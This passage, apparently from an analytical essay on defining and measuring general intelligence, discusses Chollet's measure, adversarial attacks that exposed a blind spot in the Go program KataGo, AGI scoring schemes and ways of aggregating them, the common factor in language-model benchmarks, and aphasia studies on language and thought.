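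The more a learner would have to change the simplest rule that worked in training, the higher a task's generalisation difficulty. In an example adapted from Chollet, a learner has to label numbers "true" or "false", and sees in training that −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true. The simplest rule that fits is that positive numbers are true, but this rule fails in the test, where −0.1 is also true.

Chollet measures all three quantities relative to the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough. The invented numbers below show how the fraction differs among three systems that reach the same skill.

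| System | Generalisation difficulty | Priors | Experience | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program with the solution built in | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fast learner | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Slow learner | 0.5 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 0.1 |

The built-in program scores zero because its developers left nothing for it to work out. By this measure, the slow learner needs sixteen times as much experience as the fast one, because information counts again if the learner failed to absorb it the first time. Deep Blue resembles the built-in program, and AlphaZero resembles the slow learner. AlphaZero played roughly 44 million games of chess against itself, which would take a person about 12,000 years at ten games a day.

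Nobody can calculate these numbers for a real system because they depend on the lengths of shortest programs, which cannot be computed. Universal intelligence is incomputable for the same reason. Chollet recommends comparing only systems that start with similar knowledge, on the same tasks and at the same level of skill. He published ARC, a set of puzzles that each follow a new rule, to make such comparisons possible. Later versions include ARC-AGI-3.

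Chen and colleagues object that slow learning need not mean less intelligence. They argue that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level is as good a player as one who took a single year. That is true of their chess, but most people would expect the faster learner to do better if both took up Go, and a measure of general intelligence should cover how well they would learn a new game as well as how well they play chess. The objection is stronger if the slow learner can eventually master anything. A machine that needed a century of practice for each new skill, but could complete that practice in an afternoon, would be extremely useful and, by many definitions, extremely general. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, seems right to treat efficient learning as one sign of intelligence but probably not all of it.

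### Beating a superhuman Go program

Narrow systems can also fail in ways that no competent person would, even within their own domain. The best evidence comes from KataGo, a Go program that learned by playing itself, much as AlphaZero did. KataGo plays at a superhuman level with about 64 "visits" per move, which means it examines roughly 64 positions before choosing each move.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker to play against a frozen copy of the Go program KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network to predict its replies, but otherwise it could only place stones or pass like any other player. When KataGo played without search, the first version of the attacker won 99.9% of games by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers then stopped KataGo from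 passing while it could still affect the result, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

Another attacker, trained against the corrected program, found a more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo playing at 4,096 visits a move. Even when KataGo used 10 million visits a move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware, the attacker won 72% of 50 games.

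The attacker loses to human amateurs but beats KataGo, which beats professionals. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the same trick by studying the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. The researcher won even after giving the bot a head start of nine stones, which is enough for a professional to beat practically anyone.

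KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with such rings. The original attacker then almost always lost, until Wang and colleagues trained it further and it began to win again. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two other repairs. The first alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The second replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. New attackers beat every version, nearly always with some form of ring.

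| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 2022 | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| After practice with rings, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| After more practice, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| After still more practice, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |

The win rates come from different attackers, so they don't show a steady trend. The repairs helped somewhat. *Iterated adversarial training*, a web page that accompanies the research, reports that another attacker beat the version from the nine rounds in 81% of games at 512 visits, but in only 4% at 4,096 visits. Still, an experienced player can explain the defence to a beginner, whereas KataGo practised on many examples without learning to recognise rings in general.

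These experiments are convincing evidence that a system can play Go far better than people do while lacking some of the concepts they use. They are a weaker reason than the others for calling KataGo narrow, because a Go program without this weakness would be just as narrow, and people have blind spots too, such as optical illusions. The main difference here is that a person who lost this way would probably watch for rings in the next game, while KataGo will keep losing to the same trick until somebody retrains it.

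### One method, several networks

DeepMind used the same AlphaZero training method for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but trained a separate network for each. "AlphaZero" can refer to either the method or the networks, so its success at three games doesn't show that any one network is more general than AlphaGo. The chess network can't play Go at all, and learning Go didn't make the method any quicker at learning chess.

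Chollet's theory also separates the training method from the trained network. Under this theory, the method might count as intelligent, but the network is only its product, no more intelligent than the paper on which a mathematician writes a proof. That comparison is too harsh for a network that can handle positions nobody has seen before, but it is a useful correction when people credit the network with the breadth of the method or the intelligence of the engineers who chose the method and set it up, as they often do.

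Even AlphaZero's method has a fairly limited range. It needs exact rules, a clear result and a simulator that can play millions of games with little compute, none of which exist for raising a child or running a hospital. In 2019, Chollet knew of no application of AlphaZero outside board games. DeepMind has since adapted the method to find faster ways of multiplying matrices and, in AlphaProof, to prove theorems. The method applies more broadly than it first appeared to, but engineers had to turn each new problem into something like a game first.

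In people, the same brain learns new skills and stores them. A chess player who learns Go can still play chess afterwards and may use ideas from one game in the other. A single machine could also do this if it kept learning and retained what it had learned.

### The Levels of AGI table

In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind rate each system's performance from level 0 to 5 and separately classify the system as narrow or general. From level 2 upwards, they compare it only with adults who have the relevant skill, such as people fluent in English for a system that writes English. The examples below use their 2023 placements.

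| Level | Performance | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | | Calculator software | People doing small tasks through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | None yet |
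| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaZero, AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet (this would be superintelligence) |

A chess program that improves reaches a higher level of performance but remains narrow. To count as general at a given level, a system has to perform at that level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Performance and generality are rated separately, so in 2023 ChatGPT was more general than AlphaZero but performed at a much lower level.

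Some of the placements are questionable. Morris and colleagues say that a definition should be based on what a system can do rather than how it does it. A calculator outperforms every human at arithmetic, so it should be with AlphaZero at level 5. They put it at level 0 because it isn't AI, which is a judgement about how it works. In Go, "better than all humans" is true of ordinary play but not of play against someone looking for a weakness, since a person who knew the ring trick could beat KataGo and Leela Zero, another program of the same kind.

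The table's larger problem is that it has six levels of performance but only two of generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports this criticism from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who propose five levels of generality in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). More levels would help classify systems such as AlphaZero's training method, which is broader than a chess program but much narrower than a person. Morris and colleagues also leave open which tasks belong in the range and what share of them a system must master, though they expect the share to be very high but below 100%. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the table, finds that existing tests don't cover the full breadth of human cognition. Combining results from many tasks is a separate problem.

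### Bundles, look-up tables and language models

A collection of narrow AI systems might be general even if no single one of them is. Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that general capabilities could come from a large collection of specialised AI services rather than from a single agent. If generality is defined by the tasks a system can do, such a collection can be general if it covers enough of them, regardless of how many programs it contains.

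A bundle has more trouble with tasks that cross domains. A Go program, a telephone dialler and a model of human sleep would not produce the prank call unless something connected them. A thousand skills form 499,500 pairs, so developers can't prepare for every combination. A bundle is general in the sense of being able to learn only if one part can combine the specialists and create new ones. Drexler's proposal does include services that develop other services, like the program described earlier that trains specialists on request, so it isn't a counterexample to excluding single-task skill from general intelligence.

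In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a table containing every possible conversation of up to an hour, with a sensible reply at each point. A machine that looked up its replies in the table would converse as well as a person, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster. In 2026, the philosopher Tim Maudlin used this example in a comment on a Daily Nous article to argue against Chen and colleagues, who start from the idea that a system is generally intelligent if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that people can. Maudlin argued that the table could meet this standard for anything done by keyboard, yet only the people who filled it in would be intelligent.

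No such table could exist, because 30 symbols can form about $10^{1477}$ different texts of 1,000 characters, and the visible universe has only about $10^{80}$ atoms. Maudlin replies that the table's size doesn't matter, because the example only has to show that intelligence and good answers are different things.

The example does show this, and it is a problem for any definition that considers only behaviour. Asking the machine to learn something doesn't help, because if someone explained a new card game during the conversation, the table would already contain replies suitable for a person who had just learned it. Chollet's measure correctly gives the table a score of zero because the table starts with the whole solution, like the built-in program above. But to use this measure, a judge must know something about how a system came by its answers.

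Maudlin argues that we infer intelligence from behaviour because it is the best explanation of the behaviour, and that the best explanation depends on what else we know. Good chess is strong evidence of general intelligence in a person, who can only have learned it, but almost no evidence of it in Deep Blue. Maudlin also says that language models are proof that an unintelligent system can give good answers and still be much smaller than the universe. That assumes language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. A real machine can't store an answer to everything, so looking up the answer is not a plausible explanation when it does well on problems that are new to everyone. AI systems have solved such problems by proving theorems that no mathematician had proved before.

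Language models are less narrow than AlphaZero, even though their basic training has only one objective, predicting the next word. The objective is a poor guide to what a system learns, which also depends on the training data. The models described earlier that learned from Lichess games also predicted the next symbol in a text, but they could only play chess. A model that predicts recipes, legal arguments, computer programs and love letters has to pick up something about all of them. Evolution, too, selected human ancestors for little more than successful reproduction, yet humans can do many other things.

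The breadth of a language model has to be judged by measuring what it can do and learn, because its training objective doesn't show whether it is broad or narrow. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the leading models were already AGIs because they could discuss so many topics and attempt so many tasks. Morris and colleagues replied that breadth isn't enough if the answers are often wrong. In 2019, Chollet had doubted how well deep-learning systems could learn, because they seemed to need examples very close to any problem they were to solve, but allowed that later systems might do better. Both objections are reasonable for particular models, but neither applies to every system that learns by predicting text.

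### Whether the bar keeps rising

Supporters of AI have long complained that critics change the standard whenever a machine meets it. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field, wrote that critics greeted each success by saying "that's not thinking". Another writer, Reed, remarked that a person who beat the world chess champion would seem very bright, but a machine that does it isn't given the same credit.

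Chollet argues that because nobody is born knowing chess, a human champion must have learned it with abilities that would also work on other tasks. A chess program may play equally well without such abilities. On this view, critics who had expected a champion program to be generally intelligent were wrong about what chess requires. Deep Blue's success showed their mistake without changing what they meant by general intelligence.

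Generality was an early goal of AI, but not every definition of AI required it. In 1950, long before any machine played chess well, Turing suggested that a machine might learn as a child does. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, wanted machines that could do tasks nobody had prepared them for. Deep Blue never met that standard. It did meet the definition that Marvin Minsky, another founder, gave in 1968, which was making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. Anyone who had accepted Minsky's definition and then denied that Deep Blue was a success for AI had changed their standard.

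Something similar may be happening with language. Researchers used to say that only a machine with general intelligence could translate or understand ordinary text. Morris and colleagues argue that the Turing test is an inadequate test of AGI because language models pass some versions of it. That reasoning works only if we already know that the models aren't AGIs. Their better reason is that the test often measures how easily people are fooled.

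Critics can fairly reject a test after a machine passes it if they can point to a shortcut the machine took and name something it still can't do as a result. Deep Blue's critics could easily do both. To avoid the same argument next time, critics should say before the test what result would change their minds and whether it would matter how the machine achieved it.

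## Scoring a system whose abilities are uneven

A chess program is easy to classify as narrow because it does only one thing. A language model does many things, some much better than people and some much worse, so reaching a single verdict requires combining its scores. People who agree on every score can still reach different verdicts if they combine the scores differently.

### Ten human abilities

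*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's. To make this measurable, the paper uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human cognition, which comes from more than a century of research on which test scores tend to rise and fall together. The theory puts a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. The paper derives ten abilities from the middle level, makes each worth 10% of the total score, and counts a score of 100% as AGI.

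| Ability | Example of a test | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden rule for sorting cards from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
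| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil, and answer factual questions without inventing anything | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the flat shape that folds into a given cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
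| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each ability has narrower parts with their own points. Reasoning, for example, consists of induction (4 points), deduction (2), understanding what other people believe (2), planning (1) and adapting to feedback (1). GPT-5 lost two points for induction and one for adapting. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the weights are a choice. They weighted the ten abilities equally to reward breadth, but it isn't obvious that understanding other people's beliefs should count the same as calculus.

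The scheme describes tasks and doesn't supply a fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a model with the best tests available at the time. That makes it harder for a company to train a model on the answers, but two careful graders could disagree by several points.

GPT-5 got zero for storing memories because it couldn't keep learning after its training, which Hendrycks and colleagues compare to amnesia. Developers can partly compensate by giving a model a long transcript of everything so far, just as they can give it a search engine to make up for its unreliable recall of facts. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", and argue that long transcripts take a lot of computing and won't be enough for work that lasts for weeks.

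As of August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so 57% is not an estimate for current models. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) includes a forecast by Adam Khoja, who helped write the definition. He saw a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note to the article, he added that newer models had increased his confidence in this forecast.

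### Capping scores at human level

A system can earn at most ten points for an ability, however well it performs. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics, and so would a model that proves theorems no mathematician could prove. According to Khoja and Hiscott, GPT-5 knew far more than any human and was much faster at reading, writing and mathematics. But it got only nine points for knowledge and three for speed, with one point each for the reading, writing and arithmetic speed tests and none for the other seven, such as reacting to a signal or moving a pointer.

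A definition of AGI based on matching humans needs some cap like this, because without one a calculator that scored 1,000 for mathematics and zero for everything else would average 100 and count as an AGI. But a capped total can't distinguish a well-educated adult from a superintelligence. It also leaves out how far a system with uneven abilities exceeds people in its best subjects. Of two systems that score 57%, one might be merely competent at those subjects and the other better at them than any expert. Estimating what a system could discover, or how much harm it could do, requires the scores without the cap.

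### Whether strengths can make up for gaps

Even with a cap on scores, an average lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. A system that scores 100 for nine abilities and 0 for language averages 90, while a system that scores 60 for all ten averages 60.

| Rule | Gapped system, language at 0 | Gapped system, language at 1 | Even system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 90 | 90.1 | 60 |
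| Geometric mean | 0 | 63 | 60 |
| Harmonic mean | 0 | 9 | 60 |
| Minimum | 0 | 1 | 60 |

The arithmetic mean puts the gapped system far ahead. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, puts it last, because a single zero makes the product zero. But if the gapped system learns a few words and its language score rises from 0 to 1, its geometric mean rises to 63 and it overtakes the even system, although it still can't hold a conversation. Any language score above about 0.6 is enough to overtake the even system. Under the harmonic mean, which is stricter, the gapped system would need a language score of about 13.

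All four rules belong to one family. For $n$ abilities with scores $s_i$, the generalised mean is

$$M_p=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Setting $p=1$ gives the arithmetic mean and $p=-1$ the harmonic mean. As $p$ approaches 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean, and as $p$ falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the minimum. Lowering $p$ reduces how much a high score on one ability can offset a low score on another.

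Under the arithmetic mean, a point counts the same in every ability, so gaining ten points in mathematics fully offsets losing ten in memory. Under the geometric mean, equal proportional gains count equally, so going from 1 to 2 in language is worth as much as going from 50 to 100 in reasoning. That is hard to believe, and it makes the result depend on tiny differences near zero that no test could measure reliably. Under the minimum, other abilities cannot compensate for the weakest one, so a system could improve enormously at the other nine without changing its score.

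Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that a general intelligence must be adequate at every essential ability, and that the arithmetic mean hides serious failures. Fourati's alternative is to average $M_p$ over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1. On this measure, GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%. (The arithmetic mean for GPT-5 in Fourati's calculation is 58%, slightly different from the 57% above.)

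Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, although its zero for memory storage should make the mean 0%. To avoid this, Fourati replaces a zero with one millionth of a full score. If the replacement were 1% of a full score, GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 39%, and if it were a billionth, about 8%. Nobody can say which replacement is right, because no test is precise enough to distinguish a millionth of human memory from a billionth. The combined score of 24% also depends on the replacement, but less strongly.

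Fourati also notes that versions of GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support, since there is no particular reason for a score across ten abilities to equal a score on one kind of puzzle. Fourati's general complaint about the arithmetic mean is still reasonable. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, and they warn that a system with a total of 90% and no memory storage would be badly impaired. They recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

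The strict rules also have a serious problem. A person born blind who excelled at everything else would have much the same profile as the gapped system, with the gap in vision instead of language. The minimum and the geometric mean would both score this person's general intelligence at zero, which is absurd. A gap in memory storage may well be worse than a gap in vision, since learning anything new depends on memory. No rule that treats all ten abilities alike can reflect this. Choosing $p$ doesn't determine which gaps matter, so somebody has to make that judgment separately.

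*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, proposes assessing a system on ten separate faculties instead of giving it a single score. The faculties differ somewhat from those of Hendrycks and colleagues and include attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking). Evaluators would compare the system's result for each faculty with those of a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school. A result below the human median for any faculty would count as a significant weakness.

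This is much like the minimum rule, and it is stricter than it sounds. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. If scores followed bell curves and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, about one person in 11 would be above all ten medians. Most people would therefore have a significant weakness by this standard. It may still be a useful target for machines, but a system that reached it would resemble an unusually well-rounded person more than a typical one.

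### Covering everything up to a given difficulty

These rules take the score for each ability as given, but systems with the same score can differ in which problems they solve. One system might score 60 by solving the easiest 60% of problems, while another solves a random 60% and fails some that a child could do. José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed a measure in 2021 that captures this difference. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard recommend it for language models in *On the Measure of a Model* (2025).

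The idea is to separate generality from capability. An agent is perfectly general if it solves every task up to some level of difficulty and none beyond it, and its capability is how high that level is. Let $\psi(h)$ be the share of tasks of difficulty $h$ that an agent solves. Its capability $\Psi$ and its spread $S$ are then

$$\Psi=\int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh \qquad\qquad S=\sqrt{\,2\int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh-\Psi^2\,}$$

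Generality is $1/S$, where $S$ is the spread, so a smaller spread means a more general agent, and a spread of zero means perfect generality. The four invented agents below face tasks whose difficulty ranges evenly from 0 to 4.

| What the agent solves | Capability | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Everything up to difficulty 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Half the tasks at every difficulty | 2 | 2 |
| Only tasks harder than 2 | 2 | 2.8 |
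| Everything up to difficulty 1 | 1 | 0 |

The three agents with a capability of 2 all solve half the tasks, so you can't tell them apart by their average scores. The agent that stops at difficulty 1 is less capable but perfectly general, which is how a general intelligence below human level would look on this measure.

Dhar and colleagues instead define the spread as how widely the solved tasks vary in difficulty. This definition doesn't work, because under it an agent that solved only tasks of difficulty 3 to 4 would be more general than one that solved everything from 0 to 4.

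Under the original measure, an even profile is not enough to make a system general. Suppose the tasks for every ability range evenly in difficulty from 0 to 4, and the gapped system solves all of them except the language tasks. It then solves 90% of tasks at every difficulty, which gives it a capability of 3.6 and a spread of 1.2. The even system has a capability of 2.4. If it solves the easiest 60% of tasks, its spread is 0 and it is more general than the gapped system. If it solves a random 60%, its spread is 1.96 and it is less general, even though its scores for the ten abilities are equal.

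This measure requires a scale of difficulty that covers very different tasks. Dhar and colleagues base difficulty on the resources needed to solve a task, but people and machines need very different resources for arithmetic and for walking. A machine that can multiply huge numbers but can't fold a shirt would look specialised on a scale based on human effort, while a person who can fold the shirt but can't do the multiplication would look specialised on a scale based on computation.

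### The common factor

Psychologists also look for generality by studying how scores vary together. Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a common factor, *g*, explained this. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that one factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance (a measure of spread) in people's scores.

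The proportion of variance that two tests share is the square of their correlation. Spearman found a correlation of 0.67 between pupils' results in French and English, so either result accounts for about 45% of the variance in the other ($0.67^2\approx0.45$). Yudkowsky's article on general intelligence mistakenly gives this figure as 67%.

AI models have a common factor too, and it is generally stronger than the human one. In a 2024 study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, it explained about 66% of the variance among 591 language models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) found that the link between the factor and a test had an average strength of 0.81, which squared is also about 66%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a factor that explained 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. In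 *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), the common factor explained almost 70%, although up to three factors were stronger than chance would predict.

Krakauer found the highest share, 90%, among 19 models on five benchmarks. When he grouped models by release date and compared them on four of the benchmarks, the share fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released after September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Krakauer suggests that models had begun to specialise, some in long chains of reasoning and others in broad recall. That is plausible, but the later figure comes from only four models, and with so few, unrelated scores could easily produce a share that large. Krakauer calls the results provisional.

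A common factor describes differences within a population, so it can't establish that any member has a general capacity. If a hundred pocket calculators differed in the length of the numbers they could handle, those that handled longer numbers would do better on every arithmetic test. A single factor would explain nearly all the differences in their scores, but none of the calculators could do anything except arithmetic. A hundred equally brilliant polymaths would show no common factor because their scores wouldn't differ, although each of them would be as general as a person can be.

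A common factor need not have a single cause. Suppose people have three unrelated skills, and each of three tests requires a different pair of them. Any two tests then share one skill and have a correlation of 0.5. One factor would account for 67% of the variance, about as much as Ilić and Gignac found in language models, although no general ability exists in this example. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made this kind of objection to Spearman in 1916, and psychologists still disagree about whether *g* is a real capacity or just a useful summary of scores.

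AI models call for further caution because, as Krakauer points out, they aren't a natural population. Developers design new models to improve on earlier ones, train them on much the same text, and aim for high scores on the same well-known benchmarks. Older models therefore score badly on nearly all of these benchmarks and newer ones score well, which produces a strong common factor whatever the models are like inside. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) describes the analogy between models and human test-takers as mathematical rather than cognitive. Ilić and Gignac themselves prefer to call what they measured "achievement" rather than intelligence.

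A common factor also misses any ability that every model lacks. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for memory storage, and a test on which everyone scores zero can't correlate with anything. Adding such a test to a set of benchmarks would leave the common factor as strong as before.

More modestly, the factor can show how much benchmarks overlap. When ten benchmarks correlate this highly, they largely measure the same thing, so good scores on all ten are weaker evidence of breadth than good scores on ten unrelated tests would be. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* draws this conclusion and argues for tests of more basic and distinct abilities.

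### Giving human tests to machines

Hendrycks and colleagues chose human tests because people are the only existing example of general intelligence. But psychologists developed the tests to compare people with one another. An ability that all healthy adults have equally would hardly affect the comparison, so the research behind the tests would tend to miss it, even if machines lacked it completely. Hendrycks and colleagues partly correct for this with questions that nearly every adult can answer, such as the one about the glass bottle, but they may well have missed other abilities that people take for granted.

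A test can also measure one ability in people and a different one in machines. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, a well-known IQ test, people complete a pattern of shapes. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models did worse than most people when they saw the pictures. When the models got the same problems described in words, they scored 15 to 40 points higher and did better than most people. The picture test measures reasoning in people because they see the shapes without effort, but in those models it largely measured visual perception, so a judge would have been wrong to attribute their low scores to poor reasoning.

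Some machine abilities have no human counterpart. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* points out that language models take in text directly, whereas people have to see, hear or touch it. The paper suggests that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it on a page. This is a sensible minimum, but it doesn't settle how much credit a machine should get for bypassing the senses.

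Dhar and colleagues object to intelligence tests for models altogether. They argue that the concept of intelligence is too unstable to measure, and that models with high scores on puzzles such as ARC aren't reliably better at practical tasks or preferred by users. This is a good reason not to rely on a single kind of puzzle, but it is a weaker objection to Hendrycks and colleagues, who test reading, writing and memory directly, and whose definition is about matching people rather than predicting which chatbot users will prefer.

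If a model can search the internet during a history test, the test measures how well it searches rather than what it remembers. But companies sell models together with their tools, so a buyer would learn little about the product from a test without them. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends testing the whole system and giving the people in the comparison the same tools. It acknowledges the odd implication that giving a person a calculator makes them more intelligent.

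## Whether a system without language or social skill could be generally intelligent

A system that scores zero for language can still score up to 90 out of 100 overall if the ability scores are combined with an arithmetic mean, but it scores zero if the overall score is the lowest ability score. Choosing between these rules partly means deciding whether anything without language could be generally intelligent, and the same question applies to social skill.

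### Minds unlike ours

The argument that a system could be generally intelligent without language or social skill goes back to Turing, although he is famous for a test that consists of conversation. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) considered what he called a very strong objection to the test, that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. Similarly, a man who pretended to be a machine would give himself away at once by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic, even though he can think. Turing replied only that the objection needn't trouble anyone if a machine does well on the test, which leaves open that a machine could fail it and still think.

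French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, uses a parable to argue that the Turing test is a test for specifically human intelligence. On a Nordic island where seagulls are the only flying animals, two philosophers can't agree on what flying is. They decide to certify that a machine flies only if they can't tell it from a seagull on radar. Bullets and soap bubbles rightly fail, but so do helicopters, jet aircraft, bats and hummingbirds, because the test detects only flight like a Nordic seagull's. French thinks an extremely intelligent being would likewise fail the Turing test if it didn't answer as a human would.

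French also predicted that only something that had experienced the world as people do could pass the test. A judge could ask both candidates to rate "Flugly" as a name for a child's teddy bear, or dry leaves as hiding places, and compare their answers with those of people polled beforehand. French thought the answers would always expose a machine, because they depend on associations that people pick up from a lifetime of experiences such as falling off bicycles and tasting strawberries. Trott later found that GPT-4's ratings of English words were closer to the human average than a typical speaker's. A model can evidently learn many such associations from text, which counts against French's prediction. His parable is unaffected, because it concerns beings that fail the test.

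The seagull parable is a good reason not to put language into the definition of intelligence just because people have it, but it is no evidence that anything without language could have broad abilities. We say that helicopters fly because our idea of flight doesn't depend on seagulls. French suggests a similarly general idea of intelligence, based on the abilities to categorise, learn new concepts, adapt old ones and draw analogies. None of these is defined in terms of language, but a mind might still need language to have them.

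Yudkowsky suggests that a mind could be general without the social abilities people evolved for outwitting each other. Such a mind could still learn about people slowly, by observing them, as it would learn about the weather. It would probably be tactless and bad at bargaining, at least at first. A mind that could never learn about people would be much more limited, because it couldn't make any plan that depended on how people react, such as the prank phone call before a Go match.

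### Four claims about language

The statement that general intelligence requires language can mean at least four things:

1. A mind needs language to have general intelligence, because it does its thinking in language.
2. A mind needs language to acquire general intelligence, even if it could manage without language afterwards.
3. A species or a machine needs language to reach achievements like those of humans, such as modern science.
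4. A mind needs language to show others that it is generally intelligent.

The claim that language is necessary for having general intelligence needs different evidence from the claim that language is necessary for acquiring it. An adult who lost all language and went on thinking as before would refute the first claim but not the second, because that person had language while growing up.

### Adults who lose their language

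Aphasia is a language impairment caused by brain damage, most often from a stroke. In *Agrammatic but numerate*, Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005) tested three men in their fifties who had severe aphasia after extensive damage to the left side of the brain. The table shows some of their scores on language tests.

| Test | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching spoken words to pictures (of 66) | 60 | 61 | 60 | 16.5 |
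| Naming pictures aloud (of 60) | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| Naming pictures in writing (of 60) | 24 | 0 | 2 | – |
| Understanding spoken sentences (of 100) | 49 | 32 | 38 | 50 |
| Judging whether written sentences are grammatical (of 40) | 26 | 35 | 21 | 20 |

In the test of spoken sentences, the men heard a sentence such as "The man killed the lion" and had to choose between a picture of that and a picture of the lion killing the man. They did no better than chance. Yet all three could do arithmetic in which order also matters, such as 59 − 13 and 13 − 59. They also solved problems with brackets, where working from left to right gives the wrong answer. One of them had been a university professor with advanced mathematical skills, but the other two also solved the problems.

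The ability to understand other minds can also survive severe language impairment. Psychologists usually measure this ability with false-belief tests. In a simple version, a man puts his keys in a drawer, someone moves them while he is out, and the test-taker has to realise that he will look in the drawer. A patient known as PH, whose grammar was severely impaired, did almost perfectly on such tests and on a harder nonverbal test about what one person thinks another believes.

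Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, review many cases of people with severe aphasia who could still plan, find their way around and reason about causes. They also cite brain scans of healthy people, in which researchers locate the areas that respond to language in each person's brain, then measure activity there during other tasks. These areas show little activity during arithmetic, formal logic, reading computer code and thinking about other people's beliefs.

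Pictures of events engage the language areas to some extent. But *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* describes two people with severe aphasia, S.A. and P.R., who could still understand such pictures, and according to Fedorenko and colleagues they performed as well as healthy people. They are almost certainly two of the men who did the arithmetic, because their initials and their scores for naming pictures in writing match. Much of the most detailed evidence therefore comes from very few people.

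Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, studied many more patients and came to a different conclusion. They gave a card-sorting test to 81 people who had had a stroke on the left side of the brain. The test-taker must work out the sorting rule from hearing only "correct" or "incorrect" after each card, and the examiner keeps changing the rule without warning. The 35 patients with normal language completed an average of 4.4 sorts out of 6, and the 46 with aphasia completed 2.6. The seven whose type of aphasia most affects comprehension completed one at most.

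In another test, 60 patients had to arrange pictures into a story. Those with aphasia averaged 35% and the others 61%, although the two groups were about equally good at matching faces.

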